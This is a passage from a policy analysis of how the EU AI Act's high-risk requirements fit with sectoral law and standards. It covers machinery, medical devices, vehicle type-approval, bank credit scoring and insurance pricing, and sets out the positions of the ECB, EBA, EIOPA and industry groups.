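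The estimate also has to be compared with the rules before and after the change. Before the change, Article 43(3) already placed the AI requirements inside the machinery procedure, as it does for medical devices, so manufacturers had no second procedure to drop. Once machinery law has its own AI requirements, manufacturers will again bear most of the cost of testing the AI and documenting its data. The change can still save them the work of satisfying two differently worded laws, but nobody seems to have measured that saving separately.

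### Machinery gets its own AI requirements

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a commentary from a French occupational risk body, says the change aims to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them. The omnibus text supports this. It requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts (binding rules made under a power in the law) that add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must provide a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start for other products.

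Privacy and other fundamental rights could still be left out, because the delegated acts are to add "health and safety requirements". Suppose a camera system stops a press when a worker comes too close. If it detects some workers less reliably than others, they are in physical danger, which machinery law can address. If it also records everyone all day, it puts their privacy at risk, and that risk is harder to express as a safety requirement. Data protection law would still apply.

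The duties of companies that use the machines could also disappear. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to follow its instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. It no longer applies directly to machinery, and the delegated acts do not have to reflect it. Workplace safety law may impose some of the same duties.

Manufacturers may also learn the details late. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a machinery delegated act, and either can extend that period by two months. The Commission could therefore adopt the act as late as the end of May 2028 and still meet the deadline, which would leave manufacturers about two months to adapt to the final wording.

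Standards should reduce this problem, because a machine that complies with the AI Act standards in the interim is presumed to meet the new machinery requirements. The manufacturers who won a sectoral law will therefore probably start with generic standards. The omnibus sets no deadline for replacing them with machinery standards for AI, so manufacturers could keep using the generic standards for years if they work well enough.

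### Medical devices stay under both laws

Medical devices, toys, recreational craft and lifts remained in Section A, where artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* still lists them after the amendment. For all these products, the omnibus lets the Commission limit the application of individual AI Act duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify which duties it limits, for which AI systems and under what conditions. It can limit a duty only if the sectoral law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall.

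For the scan reader, quality management looks like the best candidate for limiting the AI Act's requirements, since the MDR already requires a full quality management system. If the Commission limited most of Article 17 for medical devices, their makers would have much less use for EN 18286. Logging and human oversight are less likely candidates, because the Commission would have to find equivalent protection in the MDR, and MDCG's guidance describes both as areas where the AI Act adds legal obligations.

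The power covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Monitoring after sale and incident reporting are in Articles 72 and 73, so these delegated acts can't remove the parallel reporting that Team-NB complains about. MedTech Europe (2026) called the power a "potential mechanism" and said the deal did not fully resolve its concerns.

The omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards for joint compliance for products in both sections of Annex I "without undue delay". For medical devices, one document could combine EN 18286 with EN ISO 13485, the quality management standard that device makers already use. An auditor could then check a shared procedure once, which would remove much of the duplicated evidence without changing which law applies. However, the Commission may request other "standardisation deliverables" as well as harmonised standards, and guidance would lack the legal benefit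 of harmonised standards.

By 1 August 2027 the Commission must also publish guidelines on the three provisions that let manufacturers merge their paperwork. Companies can already use those provisions, but a small firm may hesitate to redesign its quality system before it knows what an auditor will accept.

The medical device industry has meanwhile turned to a revision of the MDR and IVDR. The Commission proposed it in December 2025, a month after the omnibus proposal, and it would move medical devices to Section B. According to Medical Device Network, the Commission wanted notified bodies to evaluate AI devices entirely under the MDR and IVDR to reduce duplicate paperwork. The move seems inconsistent with the omnibus proposal, in which the Commission had just reaffirmed that the AI Act should apply across sectors. The revision was still under way in June 2026, and MedTech Europe planned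 to keep campaigning on it.

If Parliament and the Council accept the move, the details will matter as much as they do for machinery. Medical device law would need its own AI requirements and a date by which they apply. Device makers would also need permission to use AI Act standards in the meantime. Otherwise, they could face new AI requirements with no standard that gives a presumption of conformity.

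## How do vehicle, banking and insurance rules take in AI requirements?

Vehicle law has been in Section B of Annex I from the start, so it gives some idea of what device makers would gain or lose if device law moved there. Banking and insurance laws are not in Annex I. The AI Act applies directly to credit scoring and some insurance pricing, but financial firms can meet parts of it by complying with existing financial rules.

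### How AI requirements reach vehicle law

A carmaker can't sell a new model in the EU until a national authority has approved the vehicle type. A testing organisation checks sample vehicles against many technical rules, and the authority issues an approval that is valid in every member state. The manufacturer must then build each car to match the approved type. Regulation (EU) 2018/858 sets out this procedure, and Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 adds safety requirements.

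AI in a car can be high-risk under the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) cover products in both sections of Annex I. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, datalawgy's newsletter summary of the drafts, gives lane assistance as one example of a safety component. But vehicles are in Section B, so the Act only requires the Commission to consider the Act's high-risk requirements when writing new vehicle rules.

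Two articles of the AI Act, as given in the European Commission's online edition, link its requirements to vehicle rules. *Article 107* concerns delegated acts under Regulation 2018/858, which update the list of technical rules that vehicles must meet. *Article 109* concerns implementing acts under Article 11 of Regulation 2019/2144, which covers automated vehicles. When either kind of act concerns AI safety components, the Commission must take Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act "into account". Lane assistance in an ordinary car is outside Article 11 of Regulation 2019/2144, so of the two provisions only Article 107 could apply to it.

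Neither provision applied until 27 July 2026. That month, the European Parliament and Council still described incorporating the AI requirements into Section B laws as a future step, which suggests that no vehicle rule yet included them.

The EU's rules on automated driving are older than the AI Act. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which the Commission adopted in August 2022, sets type-approval requirements for fully automated vehicles. It requires authorities to test the vehicle and audit the manufacturer's safety management, and manufacturers to report safety problems once the vehicles are on the road. Vehicle law therefore already had its own versions of some AI Act duties, written for one kind of product. A policy paper on the website of techUK, a British technology trade association, complained that the EU approved autonomous vehicles only in limited numbers, or "small series".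 The paper appears to date from 2025, so the limit may have changed since.

Many of the technical rules on the EU's list come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where the EU negotiates them with countries such as Japan and the United Kingdom. One example is UN Regulation No 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input. The other countries have no reason to follow the AI Act. If the Commission considers the Act only when it adds a finished UN rule to the EU list, it will be too late to change the text. The Commission would have to bring up the AI requirements during the UN negotiations, but Articles 107 and 109 don't oblige it to.

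### What the vehicle industry gets from Section B

Automotive suppliers want to keep AI rules for vehicles within vehicle law. CLEPA, their European association, calls for "a clear distinction between horizontal rules and sector-specific frameworks" in its position paper *Driving AI adoption in automotive*. DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) asked for the same treatment for other sectors with their own product safety law.

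The best argument for this is probably that car engineers already have a detailed way of reasoning about safety that can include AI. The international standard ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that cannot see a pedestrian against low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to AI components. It covers how to derive safety requirements for the AI, choose and check its training data, test it, and monitor it after release. The engineers must then combine the evidence into an argument that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe.

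This is more useful to a carmaker than a generic robustness standard because it starts from what the vehicle might do wrong. If a pedestrian detector misses a person in one frame but finds them in the next, a tenth of a second later, the car may still brake in time, but it may not if the detector misses them for two seconds. A generic measure of the share of frames with errors could treat the two cases alike if the errors added up to the same share over a test drive.

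ISO/PAS 8800 has limits as a substitute for AI Act standards, though. ISO can publish a PAS, or "publicly available specification", faster than a full standard and with less consensus. ISO/PAS 8800 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and it focuses on safety. If a driver-monitoring camera often mistakes some drivers' narrow eyes for closed ones and keeps sounding the alarm, an engineer could classify this as a nuisance, since the car errs on the side of caution. Under the AI Act, it could also be a question of discrimination.

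Articles 8 to 15 cover risks to fundamental rights, so the Commission would have to consider those risks for a new vehicle rule too. But a duty to take them into account is weak, because the Commission could consider the problem with the camera, decide that type-approval is the wrong place to deal with it, and still comply with Articles 107 and 109.

The difference from machinery is large, even though both are now in Section B:

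| | Machinery | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Must the Commission adopt AI rules? | Yes | No, the duty applies only when it adopts a relevant rule |
| What must the rules do with the AI Act's requirements? | Reflect them | Take them into account |
| Which parts of the Act? | Articles 8 to 15, 17, 19, 72 and 73 | Articles 8 to 15 |
| Deadline | 2 August 2028 | None |

Without a deadline, industries that prefer their current rules have little reason to hurry the Commission, though those that want certainty about AI may be less willing to wait.

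The wait also affects testing. The Act's regulatory sandboxes are open to Section B products only to the extent that sectoral law has taken in the AI requirements. Article 60a, added by the Digital Omnibus, partly gets around this limit. Member states may now let companies test AI in Section B products under real-world conditions, such as on public roads, if the company agrees a testing plan with the authority. The stated purpose is to verify that the AI meets Articles 8 to 15, although carmakers do not yet have to meet them. The results could still help the Commission decide which of the requirements make sense for vehicles.

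### Credit scores and insurance premiums

In finance, the AI requirements come from the Act itself. Annex III, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lists AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, except AI used to detect financial fraud. It also lists AI used for risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not list motor insurance, home insurance or credit scoring of companies.

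A bank would find it hard to avoid the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that systems based on profiling cannot use the Act's exemption for low-risk uses. Scoring a person's finances from their personal data is almost always profiling. A system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if any of its functions is a high-risk use, according to *High risk AI in financial services*, a summary of the guidelines by the Irish law firm William Fry. A customer service assistant that also scores loan applicants would therefore have to meet the requirements in full.

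As with recruitment software, the provider assesses these systems itself, without a notified body. The European Commission can change this through a delegated act, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Following a harmonised standard can let some product manufacturers avoid an outside audit. A bank currently needs no such audit, but following a standard would still give it a presumption of conformity if a supervisor later questioned the score.

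### What financial firms can skip

Article 17(4), on quality management, gives financial firms the most relief. EU financial law already regulates how banks and insurers organise their decisions, controls and responsibilities, and if a firm follows those rules, the Act treats most of its quality management duty as fulfilled. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, the firm still needs the Act's risk management system, monitoring after release and procedures for reporting serious incidents.

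The same paragraph requires firms to take harmonised standards into account, but it doesn't specify what this means for a firm that relies on its governance rules instead. The most likely reading is that a bank need not adopt EN 18286, the generic standard, but should check its own procedures against it. If supervisors read the sentence more strictly, banks would in effect have to follow the generic standard anyway.

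Financial firms may also keep the AI documentation and logs with the records that financial law already requires. A bank that only uses a scoring system, such as one it bought, can meet its duty to monitor the system by following its existing governance rules.

These provisions all concern the organisation. Credit-scoring systems must still meet the requirements on data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, so banks will need JTC 21's generic standards for those as much as anyone else.

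The provisions also depend on who counts as a "financial institution", a term the Act does not define. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a compilation of member states' views on the omnibus, Ireland asked for a definition, perhaps as a list of financial laws. The final omnibus did not add one. A software company that sells scoring models to banks but is not regulated under financial law would presumably have to build the full quality management system.

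### Who checks the bank

Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the national authority that supervises a financial firm also enforces the AI Act for AI directly connected with the firm's financial services. This would not include a bank's hiring software. Member states may choose another authority if they ensure coordination. Recital 158, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the financial authorities build the AI checks into their existing supervision.

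The omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but it kept this arrangement for systems that financial institutions provide. If a large bank trained its own language model and used it to score borrowers, the national financial supervisor would still be in charge.

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks but does not enforce the AI Act. In its opinion of 13 March on the omnibus proposal, it welcomed the provisions that let banks rely on financial law, because they prevent double reporting (European Central Bank, 2026). It also noted that banking supervisors oversee the soundness of banks and in general "will not or cannot" review the AI Act's requirements. A bank could therefore fulfil an AI duty by following a banking rule, without the banking supervisor ever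 checking what the AI duty was meant to protect.

For example, a bank might put 1,000 borrowers in one risk grade and predict that 4% will default. If 40 do, the prediction was right, and a supervisor checking whether the bank holds enough capital has little to object to. But if 10 of the defaults came from one group of 500 borrowers and 30 from the other 500, the bank charged the first group as if 4% of them would default, when only 2% did.

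The ECB proposed a clear legal basis for passing relevant information to the authorities that enforce the Act. Article 74 explicitly covers only reporting by those authorities to the ECB, and the omnibus left the article unchanged.

### Where banking law and the Act overlap

In a November 2025 mapping exercise, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, compared the Act with EU banking and payments law, focusing mainly on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions and considered the two sets of rules complementary, though it expected banks to need some effort to combine them. It saw no immediate need for new or revised EBA guidelines.

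The ECB was more concerned about the overlap between credit scoring and the "internal models" that banks can use to calculate how much capital they need. The Act does not treat internal models as high-risk, but banking law requires them to play an essential role in credit decisions, which ties them closely to the scoring models that are high-risk. One supervisor might want a bank to add a variable because it improves default predictions, while another wants it removed because it is a proxy for ethnicity. The ECB expected the two supervisors to assess the models at different times and conceded that even good information exchange would not fully solve the problem.

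The two findings are compatible because the EBA compared the texts of the laws, while the ECB worried about how two authorities would apply them to the same bank.

The Luxembourg bankers' association, ABBL, wants to go further and exempt models "already validated under prudential frameworks" from duplicate obligations. This is reasonable for documentation and tests of overall accuracy. Extending the exemption to the data and bias requirements would be a mistake, because a model can pass a capital check and still be inaccurate for a whole group, as in the example. ABBL also asks that fraud prevention tools not automatically count as high-risk, but the credit-scoring entry already exempts fraud detection.

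The ECB's most specific request was that the Act exclude simple statistical models, such as logistic regression, from the high-risk class when a bank uses them on their own for credit scoring. Its reason was that they are not the "black boxes" that the stricter rules were written for. A logistic regression gives each fact about an applicant a fixed weight and turns the total into a probability of default. Banks have used such models for decades, and anyone with the weights can see why an applicant got a particular score.

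This argument covers only part of the reason for the rules. Recital 58, in the text from artificialintelligenceact.eu, also cites the danger that such systems discriminate or repeat historical patterns of discrimination. A regression that weights postcode heavily can do that even if it is transparent. Transparency makes the problem easier to find, but only if someone checks for it. The omnibus did not change the entry on credit scoring, though the Commission could still address the question in guidelines, as the ECB also suggested. The ECB asked for better coordination between the Commission's guidance and the EU's financial supervisors, but did not request a separate AI standard for banks.

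### Insurance guidance outside the high-risk class

In August 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on AI governance, addressed to national supervisors. It covers AI in the insurance sector that the Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, such as motor insurance pricing and much of claims handling.

EIOPA explained how supervisors should apply existing insurance law to AI, without creating new obligations. Its headings resemble the AI Act's requirements: fairness, data governance, record-keeping, explainability, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It expects insurers to do more where the possible harm is greater, and planned further guidance on particular uses where needed.

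An insurer may therefore face similar questions about its health and motor pricing models, but with different legal consequences. For health pricing, it must meet the AI Act, and complying with a cited harmonised standard would give it a presumption of conformity. For motor pricing, it answers to its supervisor under insurance law, and no AI Act standard can give it that presumption. It could still use the same tests for both, and would have good reason to do so if it has one team of actuaries and data scientists.
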